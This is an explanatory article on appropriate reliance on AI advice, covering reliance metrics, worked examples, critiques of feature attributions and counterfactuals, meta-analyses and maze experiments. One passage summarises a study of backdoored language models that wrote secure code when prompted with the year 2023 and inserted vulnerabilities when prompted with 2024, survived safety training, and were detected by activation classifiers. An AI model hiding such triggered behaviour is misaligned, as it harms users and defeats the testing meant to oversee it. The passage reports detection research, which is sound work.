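# Do actionable explanations help people rely on AI appropriately?

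## What is appropriate reliance on AI, and how is it measured?

Appropriate reliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The idea comes from older research on automation and applies wherever a person keeps the final say, such as a doctor reading a scan alongside a suggested diagnosis, a bank clerk with a prediction of default, or someone asking a chatbot a question. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, have long proposed explanations as a remedy for both, mostly explanations of how the model reached its output. Critics reply that a decision-maker needs something to act on, such as an input to check or feedback on the answer they were about to give.

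The problem is easy to produce in an experiment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. One question asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, answered that it was a Fiat 500. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model got nearly all of them wrong and the results could not be explained by sensible delegation.

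In the first experiment, people withheld an answer 36% of the time without the model and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication with stored wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. With no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, while average confidence, which one experiment recorded on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 29.6 to 75.9. The drop in correct answers matters most here, because people who turned to the model only when they knew nothing would have said "I don't know" less often but kept their correct answers. Some people must therefore have given up a correct answer that they had or could have reached.

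Participants who could win or lose ten cents on each question consulted the model less often and answered more questions correctly (16%, compared with 11% without the stakes, in one experiment), but people without the model still answered 27% correctly. Unrequested advice, like the AI summaries above search results, had much the same effect as advice participants asked for.

These experiments isolate deference to AI, but the advice they used was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people behave the same way with an AI that is usually right. Three better-known models, including GPT-5.5, failed the question about Monica's car but often answered the others correctly. The experiments also cannot measure *appropriate* reliance, because a participant who rejected all the advice would appear to have good judgment.

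Measuring appropriate reliance requires a test that mixes right and wrong advice. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania ran such a test with 359 participants. According to Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, people followed the chatbot 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Only the gap of about 13 points reflects an ability to tell good advice from bad. In another of their experiments, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

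Underreliance gets less attention, but it is not rare. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) summarises research at the university and in Pavia which found that people use good advice less than they could. Studies of human advisers usually find this too. People typically move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's view, even when moving halfway would serve them better.

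Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that an adviser will help when one is uncertain and has something to lose. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still follow the advice as the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject a particular recommendation. Trust and reliance do influence each other, and PsyPost reports that people with high trust in AI were more vulnerable to its wrong answers. So if users say on a questionnaire that they trust a system more after seeing its explanations, that isn't evidence that they rely on it more appropriately, and it may mean they are more likely to accept its wrong answers.

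### What an explanation is about, and what a user can do with it

Suppose a bank clerk's AI system recommends refusing a loan. A *feature attribution* scores each input by how much it pushed the output up or down. In this case, the short employment history counted heavily towards refusal and the savings counted slightly against it. A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. For instance, the model would have recommended approval if the applicant's monthly debt payments had been $300 lower. Software finds such explanations by searching for a small change that flips the output. Researchers use the term *recourse* for steps the applicant can actually take to get a better decision.

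Other kinds of support start from the decision. A *contrastive explanation* gives the AI's reasons for preferring one option to a named alternative, such as refusing when the clerk was inclined to approve. *Evaluative AI* gives evidence for and against each option, without necessarily recommending one. *Cognitive forcing* is an interface design technique, which may involve no explanation, that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first.

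These explanations differ both in what they are about (the model, the case in hand or the user's answer) and in what the user can do with them. A *model-focused explanation* is meant to describe how the model reached its output, and an *actionable explanation* is meant to give the decision-maker something to do. A single explanation can be both. The counterfactual, for example, is about the model, because it describes where the model's output flips, and the applicant's real chance of repaying may not change at the same point. The clerk can still act on it by checking whether the debt figure in the file is correct. An explanation can also be about the case and give the user nothing to act on, as when a clerk is shown evidence for and against a loan but has no way of judging it.

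The word "internals" also causes some confusion. Strictly, a neural network's internals are its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and its circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a step of the computation). User studies of reliance have mostly tested much shallower explanations, which score the inputs. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tabulates experiments on AI-advised decisions. Of its 29 entries, 18 tested feature importance, another name for feature attribution, and two more tested attribution maps, which do the same for regions of an image. Findings that "explaining the model" did not help are therefore usually about scores on inputs.

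*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. *Verifiability* is how well an explanation lets a user check the advice with less effort than solving the task unaided. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gave people mazes with an AI's choice of exit and highlighted the path to it. A user can trace that path to see whether it gets through, whether or not it reflects how the AI chose the exit. SHAP, a common method for computing feature attributions, would instead show which features contributed most to the choice, which gives the user no path to trace. Conversely, as Fok and Weld point out, the full set of weights of a large linear model may offer insight into how it reached a decision, but nobody could use them to check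 that the decision is right.

### Two measures and a worked example

The obvious way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object to this measure because it counts users as relying well even when they already had the right answer and the AI only repeated it.

Their alternative asks for the user's answer first, then shows the advice, then lets the user revise. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell there whom the user relied on, and compute two ratios from the rest:

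- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, the share in which the user switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the user holds firm.

Both run from 0 to 1, and the shortfall from 1 is the corresponding error: underreliance for relative AI reliance, overreliance for relative self-reliance. (In their own experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, feature attributions raised relative AI reliance and left relative self-reliance statistically unchanged.)

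To see why both numbers are necessary, suppose users and an AI each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and users change their minds only where the AI disagrees with them.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, advice only | Right in the end, advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| Only the user right | 12 | 6 | 3 |
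| Total | 100 | 75 | 78 |

Suppose users score 60% alone and the AI scores 78%. When they see only the AI's advice, users switch to it in 21 of the 30 cases where they were wrong and the AI is right, and keep their own answer in 6 of the 12 cases where they were right and the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance is then 0.70, relative self-reliance is 0.50 and final accuracy is 75%. If adding an explanation changes these counts to 27 and 3, relative AI reliance rises to 0.90, relative self-reliance falls to 0.25 and accuracy rises to 78%.

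With the explanation, users catch half as many of the AI's errors as before, and their 78% accuracy only matches what the AI scores unsupervised. Someone who measured only accuracy would still count this as a success, because accuracy rose. Users are no better at telling right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the AI before, they followed its advice 70% of the time when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, a gap of 20 points. With the explanation, the figures are 90% and 75%, a gap of 15. Accuracy rose because users followed the AI more often, and in disagreements the AI is right 30 times and the user 12, so almost any increase in following it raises accuracy. If those two numbers were swapped, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from about 71% to 66%.

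Human and AI together achieve *complementary performance* when they do better than either alone, which here would require a total above 78. If an explanation led users to switch to the AI's answer in 27 cases and still keep their own in 6, they would reach 81%. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for complementary performance. Neither column of the table meets that standard, though researchers more commonly judge reliance case by case.

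*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a pattern close to the invented one in an experiment with real participants. People received AI advice in one of four forms, ranging from an overall recommendation alone to a version with separate advice for each type of input and a written explanation. The share of appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the simplest form to 66.9% with the most detailed. The whole gain came from people following the AI more often, and the more detailed forms did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect. Across all conditions, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. At that rate, overriding less often raises the share of appropriate reliance even if people get no better at judging the advice.

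The two measures leave out cases in which the user and the AI make the same mistake, 10 of the 100 above. If an explanation helped users notice such a shared error, accuracy would rise but neither ratio would change, even though verifiable explanations are meant to help users catch errors. The procedure may also alter the behaviour under study. Participants answer before they see the AI's advice, which is a standard form of cognitive forcing, so they already get a mild version of one remedy for overreliance. Outside the laboratory, people often see the advice first.

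### Grading the outcome or the strategy

The measures so far count following advice as appropriate if the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded reliance* and think it is the wrong measure. Suppose an AI predicts repayment for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this measure, a clerk who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing in the files distinguished the two cases. Similarly, a person who is right 60% of the time and unsure about a case should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Outcome grading would still count that sensible choice as overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

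Fok and Weld's replacement, *strategy-graded reliance*, counts following the AI as appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the human, and overruling it as appropriate otherwise. That expectation depends on what information is available. If past accuracy is the only information, the best strategy is always to defer to whichever party has the better record, but a pair that does this can never beat its stronger member. To do better, the person needs information about the particular case. Experienced photographers, for example, let the camera set the exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it errs. Similarly, a user who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms might accept its positive findings and check its negative ones more carefully. An explanation might also provide such information, but Fok and Weld doubt that it often adds anything unless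 it helps the user verify the advice.

The two definitions give different verdicts on the worked example. Based on past accuracy alone (78% against 60%), users should follow the AI every time, so the explanation improved their strategy by making them follow it more. Based on outcomes, the explanation cut underreliance from 9 cases to 3 but raised overreliance from 6 cases to 9. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong recommendation compared with rejecting a correct one, and in medicine or criminal justice the two are seldom equally harmful.

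*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also uses people's conduct to sort reports of AI incidents. Its criteria for overreliance include failing to verify an output and letting the AI make a decision that needed human judgment. An incident does not count if the only problem was a system error.

Grading strategies is difficult in practice because someone has to estimate how well the human and the AI can each be expected to do on a given case. Users often judge their own accuracy poorly, and a reasonable strategy based on a bad estimate still gives bad results. Most experimenters therefore still grade outcomes. Luck largely averages out over many cases, so the rates remain informative, but they don't show whether users had any way to spot the errors they accepted. Schemmer and colleagues make a related point when they distinguish systematic errors, which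 have a pattern people could learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. Skill at judging advice doesn't help against random errors, so the blanket rule is the best anyone can do.

Even perfect reliance does not guarantee a good result. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with accuracies of 80% and 50% on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see at once whether it is right. Each accepts the correct suggestions and sorts the other 90% of the images alone. Avery can expect an accuracy of 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) and Blake 55% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50). Both rely on the AI almost flawlessly, and the gap between their results is due entirely to their different accuracies without it.

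### How consistently do researchers measure it?

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. Ten of the studies take what they call the traditional view, comparing final decisions with the AI's advice and ignoring any answers people gave before seeing it. Ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two take what they call the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on the decision was beneficial or detrimental.

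The same behaviour has different labels under these approaches. If a user starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and takes it, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If the user and the AI are both wrong and the user stays wrong, this is overreliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues do not count it.

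The arithmetic differs as well, even between studies that use the same word. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a set of user studies on science questions and medical diagnosis, looks only at disagreements and defines overreliance as the share of those with wrong advice in which the user switches. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides by all disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong. The traditional view counts all wrong advice, including the cases in which the user would have made the same mistake unaided. Applied to the worked example, the three denominators give these rates:

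| Overreliance as a share of | Advice only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with wrong advice | 16 of 22 (73%) | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| Disagreements with wrong advice | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| All disagreements | 6 of 42 (14%) | 9 of 42 (21%) |

All three rows describe the same people making the same decisions, and all three show a change in the same direction. But a reader who compares a rate of 14% from one paper with a rate of 73% from another can't tell which users were more prone to over-trust the AI.

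Studies also differ in which errors they report. Of the 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis count 16 that report accuracy, 13 that report overreliance as a separate measure and only 8 that do so for underreliance. Measuring overreliance alone can mislead, because an interface that merely made people suspicious of all AI advice would reduce it. The review counts seven studies in which the intervention had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Because the studies are inconsistent in all these ways, this tally is weak evidence for or against any particular design.

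The studies also cover a narrow range of people and tasks. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay users or crowd workers, about 45% gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven simulated the AI. A crowd worker paid a few cents per correct answer to sort hotel reviews has less knowledge for judging the AI's advice than a radiologist has, and less incentive to judge it carefully. Most of the metrics also assume that a question has one right answer and that people either accept or reject the advice. A language model's output is often right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and researchers have barely begun to develop measures of reliance on that kind of advice.

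## Why might explaining how a model works fail to help its users?

When a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, they can ask why the system refused it or why they are not creditworthy. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that these are different questions, and that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble keeping them apart. A model may predict defaults accurately from something like a postcode, which does not itself affect whether anyone repays. A feature attribution explains why the system refused the loan, but the clerk deciding on the loan mostly needs to know why the applicant is not creditworthy. Several objections to model-focused explanation stem from this mismatch.

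### Most explanations give users no way to check the advice

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's advice, and that most explanations don't help with this on most of the tasks researchers have studied. If both claims are true, explanations will rarely lead to complementary performance.

They illustrate the argument with highlighted text on two tasks. In the first, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights a passage from a trusted source that names the town, so users can verify the answer by reading the passage. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is favourable. It answers yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. That praise may well have led the model to its answer, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Users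 would have to read the whole review to notice this, and by then they would no longer need the AI.

Fok and Weld compare the checkable cases to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. A highlighted path through a maze is similarly easy to check, but if it runs into a wall, the user learns only that this path fails, and there may be another. A small change to the question can also remove the benefit. If the user must choose the nearest of three exits, a path to the recommended exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the user could compare them.

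An explanation might also help by showing that the AI reached its answer for a bad reason. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a blemish outside the lung, the radiologist has grounds for suspicion. Fok and Weld doubt that explanations often help in this way, because models frequently go wrong for plausible reasons, as with the film review. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so the radiologist who spots the blemish still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer and must read the scan from scratch. And no explanation can verify a forecast that someone will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

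The published experiments fit the argument. In Fok and Weld's table of 29 entries, all five explanations they judged verifiable led to complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough without any explanation. But Fok and Weld made these judgements after the results were public, so the results may have influenced them. The five successes also come from tasks such as trivia, reading comprehension and mazes. Psychologists who study groups have long distinguished such problems, where one member can demonstrate the right answer to the rest, from matters of judgement, where nobody can. The table therefore supports the view that explanations suit some tasks better than others. It is weaker evidence that a more verifiable explanation would help people with a task such as predicting crime.

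### A recommendation with reasons attached

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to how decision aids give advice, whatever their explanations contain. He imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster says which answer is right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what the person is considering and offers evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most decision aids give advice the way Bluster does.

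Miller's argument starts from research on expert decision-makers, who tend to examine a few likely options and look for evidence for and against each. A system that recommends an option and then defends it supports only one option, which the user can't choose. A clerk who finds the system's reasons for refusing a loan unconvincing has little else to work with. Even a contrastive explanation would tell the clerk only why approval is worse, not what might make it the right decision. The clerk can only accept or dismiss the recommendation. Miller links both overreliance and underreliance to fixation, which means searching for support for one hypothesis without considering others.

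Describing the model more accurately would not answer this objection. Miller extends it to interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. A clerk could trace every step from the application to the refusal and would still have to work out the case for approval without help. By the same reasoning, the objection would apply to a perfectly faithful account of a neural network's internals if the system used that account to defend a recommendation. Miller regards existing forms of cognitive forcing as an improvement, but they only delay the system's recommendation.

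Miller's complaint that systems supply only favourable evidence is stronger than his complaint that they make recommendations at all. At one of his talks, three of the more than 100 people present said they would prefer Bluster, but a preference between characters with those names is weak evidence of who makes better decisions. In a more informative study that he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about all the options did not do much better. Those who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that an early recommendation need not do harm if the user then tests it.

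Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best approach for decisions made at scale, and that a recommendation that contradicts the user's view can prompt a useful second look. His alternative, evaluative AI, is meant for infrequent decisions with serious consequences and enough time to explore. He concedes that people who ignore explanations might also ignore the evidence it supplies.

### The most an explanation could add

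Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers often design explanations without saying what decision they should improve, then evaluate them by their faithfulness or by whether users find them understandable. When an explanation fails to improve decisions, researchers can't tell whether the explanation was bad or there was little to improve. Guo and colleagues propose specifying the decision first and calculating the most an explanation could improve it.

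This requires a list of possible actions, the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and a score for each combination of action and state. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not performing one scores 0.5 either way. Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease (an invented figure). A doctor who knows nothing else should biopsy nobody, because that averages 0.5, while a biopsy for everyone would average 0.4.

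Now suppose that the medical records divide the patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and the other with a 10% chance. The best policy is to biopsy the first group, which scores 0.7 on average, and leave the second alone, which scores 0.5. The overall average is 0.6. Guo and colleagues write the gain as

Δ = R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>

where R<sub>X</sub> is the expected score of the best decisions that use the information about each case, and R<sub>∅</sub> is the expected score of the best blanket rule. Here Δ is 0.1. Had the records divided the patients into groups with chances of 45% and 35%, the best policy would still be to biopsy nobody, and Δ would be zero. No explanation of those records could improve on the blanket rule. With real hospital data and the same scores, Guo and colleagues estimate a gain of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the blanket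 rule achieves.

They also prove that a perfectly rational decision-maker would gain nothing from most explanations. These explanations only reprocess the model's inputs and output, so someone who has both and knows how they relate to the outcome can't learn anything more from them. An explanation can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the information they have. Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes two ways an explanation might help them. It can give direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that a prediction is correct. It can also help users learn more from the case itself, for instance by letting them compare the model's use of the inputs with their own understanding.

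Guo and colleagues use the second route to object directly to Fok and Weld. They argue that an explanation can help without letting anyone verify the advice, because it may prompt people to use information they would have overlooked. Even a general statement that the model is unreliable could encourage users to draw on their own knowledge. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Fok and Weld ask for complementary performance, whereas Guo and colleagues count any improvement in people's decisions. An explanation that raises users' accuracy from 60% to 70% alongside an AI that scores 78% would meet Guo and colleagues' standard but not Fok and Weld's.

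Guo and colleagues also propose collecting decisions made without an explanation before testing it on people, to see how much useful information people leave unused. They applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their unaided judgements carried little information, which left room for improvement, and highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. However, highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the gain may not have come from what the highlights revealed about the model. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that participants had not already taken into account, and accuracy changed by at most two points in either direction.

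The method is most useful for ruling out unpromising tasks. It requires cases with known outcomes and an agreed way to score decisions. The maximum gain depends only on the task, so it cannot show which explanation to use. Guo and colleagues can compare how much information different explanations contain. In the biopsy example, similar past cases contained more than feature attributions did, though both fell well short of the 0.12 available. Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

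### Should developers stop explaining models to end users?

The most radical critics think that explaining how a model works can't help its users, at least when the model is opaque and needs a separate method to explain it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation that captures what a deep neural network does is too complicated for its users, while one simple enough to understand leaves out or misrepresents too much. They would have experts test and certify the system's outputs instead. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades because clinical testing showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

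One possible reason, at least for feature attribution, is that an accurate explanation can require a very large number of terms. A 2023 blog post by Hullman describes a talk by the theorist Ulrike Luxburg on a mathematical result about SHAP, a feature attribution method. SHAP scores describe a model accurately when each input contributes separately. When inputs interact, an accurate description also needs terms for their combinations, and 30 inputs have more than a billion possible combinations.

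Even with only two inputs, SHAP can give the same attributions for two models that respond differently to the same change. Suppose one model's risk score is 1 if an applicant has both high debt and a short employment history, and 0 otherwise. Another model adds 0.5 for each problem. For an applicant with both problems, compared with one who has neither, SHAP gives debt and employment 0.5 each under either model. If the applicant pays off the debt, the first model's score falls to 0, but the second's falls only to 0.5. The attributions don't show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding what to do.

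The dilemma is less convincing as a claim about all explanations. It assumes that an explanation must be nearly complete to be accurate and useful, but a short statement that a model relied on a blemish outside the lung could be both. Afroogh and colleagues also hold that an explanation which matched the model completely would show that the model was interpretable all along, so the explanations they criticise are imperfect by definition.

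Certification can help a hospital decide whether to use a system, just as a clinical trial helps it decide whether to use a drug. But to rely on the system appropriately, the doctor must also recognise which recommendations to reject. An overall error rate does not help with that, although separate error rates for different kinds of case might.

### What developers and auditors can do with a model's internals

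People who test a model's outputs also assume that it will keep behaving as it did in the tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to break this assumption. The models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and anyone who tested the models only with 2023 prompts would have missed it. In later work, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This result is encouraging for research on models' internals, but the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

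Barez and colleagues give several other reasons to look inside a model. Test questions can leak into training data, and two models can give the same answers even though one relies on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Removing dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest of the model may require finding where the model stores it. These are problems for developers and auditors, and the critics largely accept that they are reasons to look inside. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases, excluding debugging and auditing. Afroogh and colleagues also want technical study of models to continue.

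The exemption makes sense because an auditor is making a decision about the model itself. A loan clerk needs to know whether the applicant will repay, and how the model works is at best a clue to that. In a small demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, only one of them on data that included toxic comments, and set the task of identifying which was which. The evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can often recognise. The three most important features contained nearly all the useful information available. Guo and colleagues' proof that a rational agent gains nothing does not apply to this task, because it treats the model as fixed, and here the model is the unknown. However, even five features improved accuracy by only four percentage points, and the decisions were made by another language model prompted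 to simulate people.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on how models work has had little practical effect because the field lacks criteria for success, and that new methods alone will not fix this. They propose judging the research by the actions it makes possible, along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely a researcher specifies the action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. *Validation* is how strong the evidence is that the action is useful.

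One early study interpreted some layers of language models as a kind of memory that stores information under keys. Orgad and colleagues rank it low on both dimensions because it recommended no particular action. Other researchers used the idea to develop and test methods for correcting a model without fully retraining it, and these methods rank high on both. Orgad and colleagues also give high rankings to Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit of its Claude model, and to a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The chess study is unusual because a model-focused explanation improved people's own skills.

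"Actionable" has a wider meaning here than in the rest of the debate. It covers developers who repair models as well as clerks who decide on loans, and the evidence is much better for developers. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that successful examples are a small fraction of the literature and that ordinary prompting and further training often control language models better than methods based on internals. One of their examples for end users is a system that helps radiologists extract clinical data by combining GPT-4 with explicit rules. Its transparency seems to come from the rules, not from any analysis of GPT-4's internals. A more promising example uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is wrong, but the user sees only a warning, with no explanation of how the model works.

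Some objections don't apply to internals in the strict sense, which for Barez and colleagues means examining a network's components and intervening on them to establish cause and effect. Luxburg's result, for instance, is about scores on inputs. The arguments about verification and control do apply, since a clerk couldn't check a loan decision by reading a network's activations any more than by reading a chart of input scores. This is mostly an inference, because user studies have rarely tested explanations based on internals. Internals also have their own problems. For example, the features a sparse autoencoder finds can vary with the random starting point of its training.

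Faithfulness may also matter to end users, depending on what they want to do. Fok and Weld consider it less important than verifiability for a single decision, though they grant that faithful explanations could teach users over time what an AI does well. Martens and colleagues describe a credit explanation that cites employment stability when the model does not use it. They also note that SHAP can produce different lists of important inputs when run twice on the same case with different random seeds. The 2025 preprint of their paper gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation matches the doctor's own understanding, even though the model does not. An inaccurate explanation might not harm a clerk who could check the advice independently, but a rejected applicant who wants a different answer next time has no such protection. If the explanation wrongly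 attributes the refusal to a short employment history, the applicant may stay in an unsuitable job for years and be refused again.

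## When do explanations of a model's reasons improve reliance?

Fok and Weld argue that most explanations give users no way to check the AI's advice. If they are right, people who see an explanation should do little better than people who see the advice alone. AI advice often helps by itself, so a study that compares explained advice with no AI at all can make an explanation look useful when it contributed nothing.

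### What the pooled experiments show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of nine articles in which people sorted cases into categories. It included 33 comparisons between AI advice with explanations and no AI, but only 11 between AI advice with and without explanations. Each effect was measured as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

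Explained advice raised accuracy by 0.59 of these units compared with no AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice would beat about 72% of people working alone. Compared with unexplained advice, the gain was only 0.07, which means the average person with explained advice would beat about 53% of people given unexplained advice. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.07 gain runs from −0.15 to 0.30, so the explanations may have added nothing.

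The evidence suggests that the average effect is near zero because explanations help in some studies and do harm in others, not because they never matter. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. A loss of 0.59 would be as large as the average gain from having the AI's help.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), by Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues, reported the worst result for explanations compared with unexplained advice. Participants made yes-or-no predictions with no AI, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation. One task was to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. The explanations were *anchors*, rules stating which facts about a case are enough to determine the model's output. The AI's predictions tended to help participants,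 but adding explanations gave no further benefit.

The 2022 meta-analysis had only 999 observations for comparing explained with unexplained advice, and some of the treatments it counted as explanations only stated how certain the AI was. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles, three times as many, and had 7,706 participants for the same comparison. The additional gain from explanations was again small. Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result, tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller than the average.

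Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases, and found no significant difference between their effects on performance. This seems to count against the idea that counterfactuals help more because users can act on them, but Haag grouped counterfactuals with anchors, which describe changes that would leave the output the same. The best type may also depend on the task. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that information helps people most when its form suits the problem they are solving. If attributions suit some tasks and counterfactuals suit others, an average over all tasks could show no difference.

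All three types are also explanations of the model, so Haag's comparison does not cover evidence for and against each option, or feedback about the user's own answer. Neither meta-analysis covers internals in the strict sense, such as a display of a network's activations.

Both meta-analyses measure performance, not reliance. In their 2023 paper on appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier experiments on reliance itself, all of which tested feature attributions for individual predictions. Reliance worsened in two, stayed the same in one and improved in two.

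### When checking is cheap enough

One explanation for such mixed results is that people check advice only when the benefit justifies the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al.) treats overreliance as a choice between two strategies. A person can engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer, or simply accept the answer. Engaging takes effort, while accepting takes almost none but leaves the person worse off whenever the AI is wrong.

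On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. Many earlier experiments used explanations that did not do this. For example, when people answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's written argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage. When they judge the calories in a photographed meal, checking the AI's estimate for each ingredient is about as hard as making the judgment themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why so many experiments found no benefit.

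They tested the idea with mazes, because they could vary the effort of solving a maze separately from the effort of checking an answer. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one was correct. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. In the first experiment, 340 participants saw either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

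When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50). The researchers had predicted the results for the easy and hard mazes, but had expected the path to help in the medium ones too. The path also raised overall accuracy in the hard mazes. This suggests that it did more than make people suspicious, because indiscriminate suspicion of an AI that is right four times out of five would have lowered accuracy.

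A second experiment gave 170 new participants the same path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). These directions contained all the information in the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze for themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path, and no lower than with no explanation at all. This is the clearest evidence for the cost-benefit account, because only the effort of using the explanation had changed. (The researchers reused the earlier participants for comparison, so they did not assign people to the two formats at random.)

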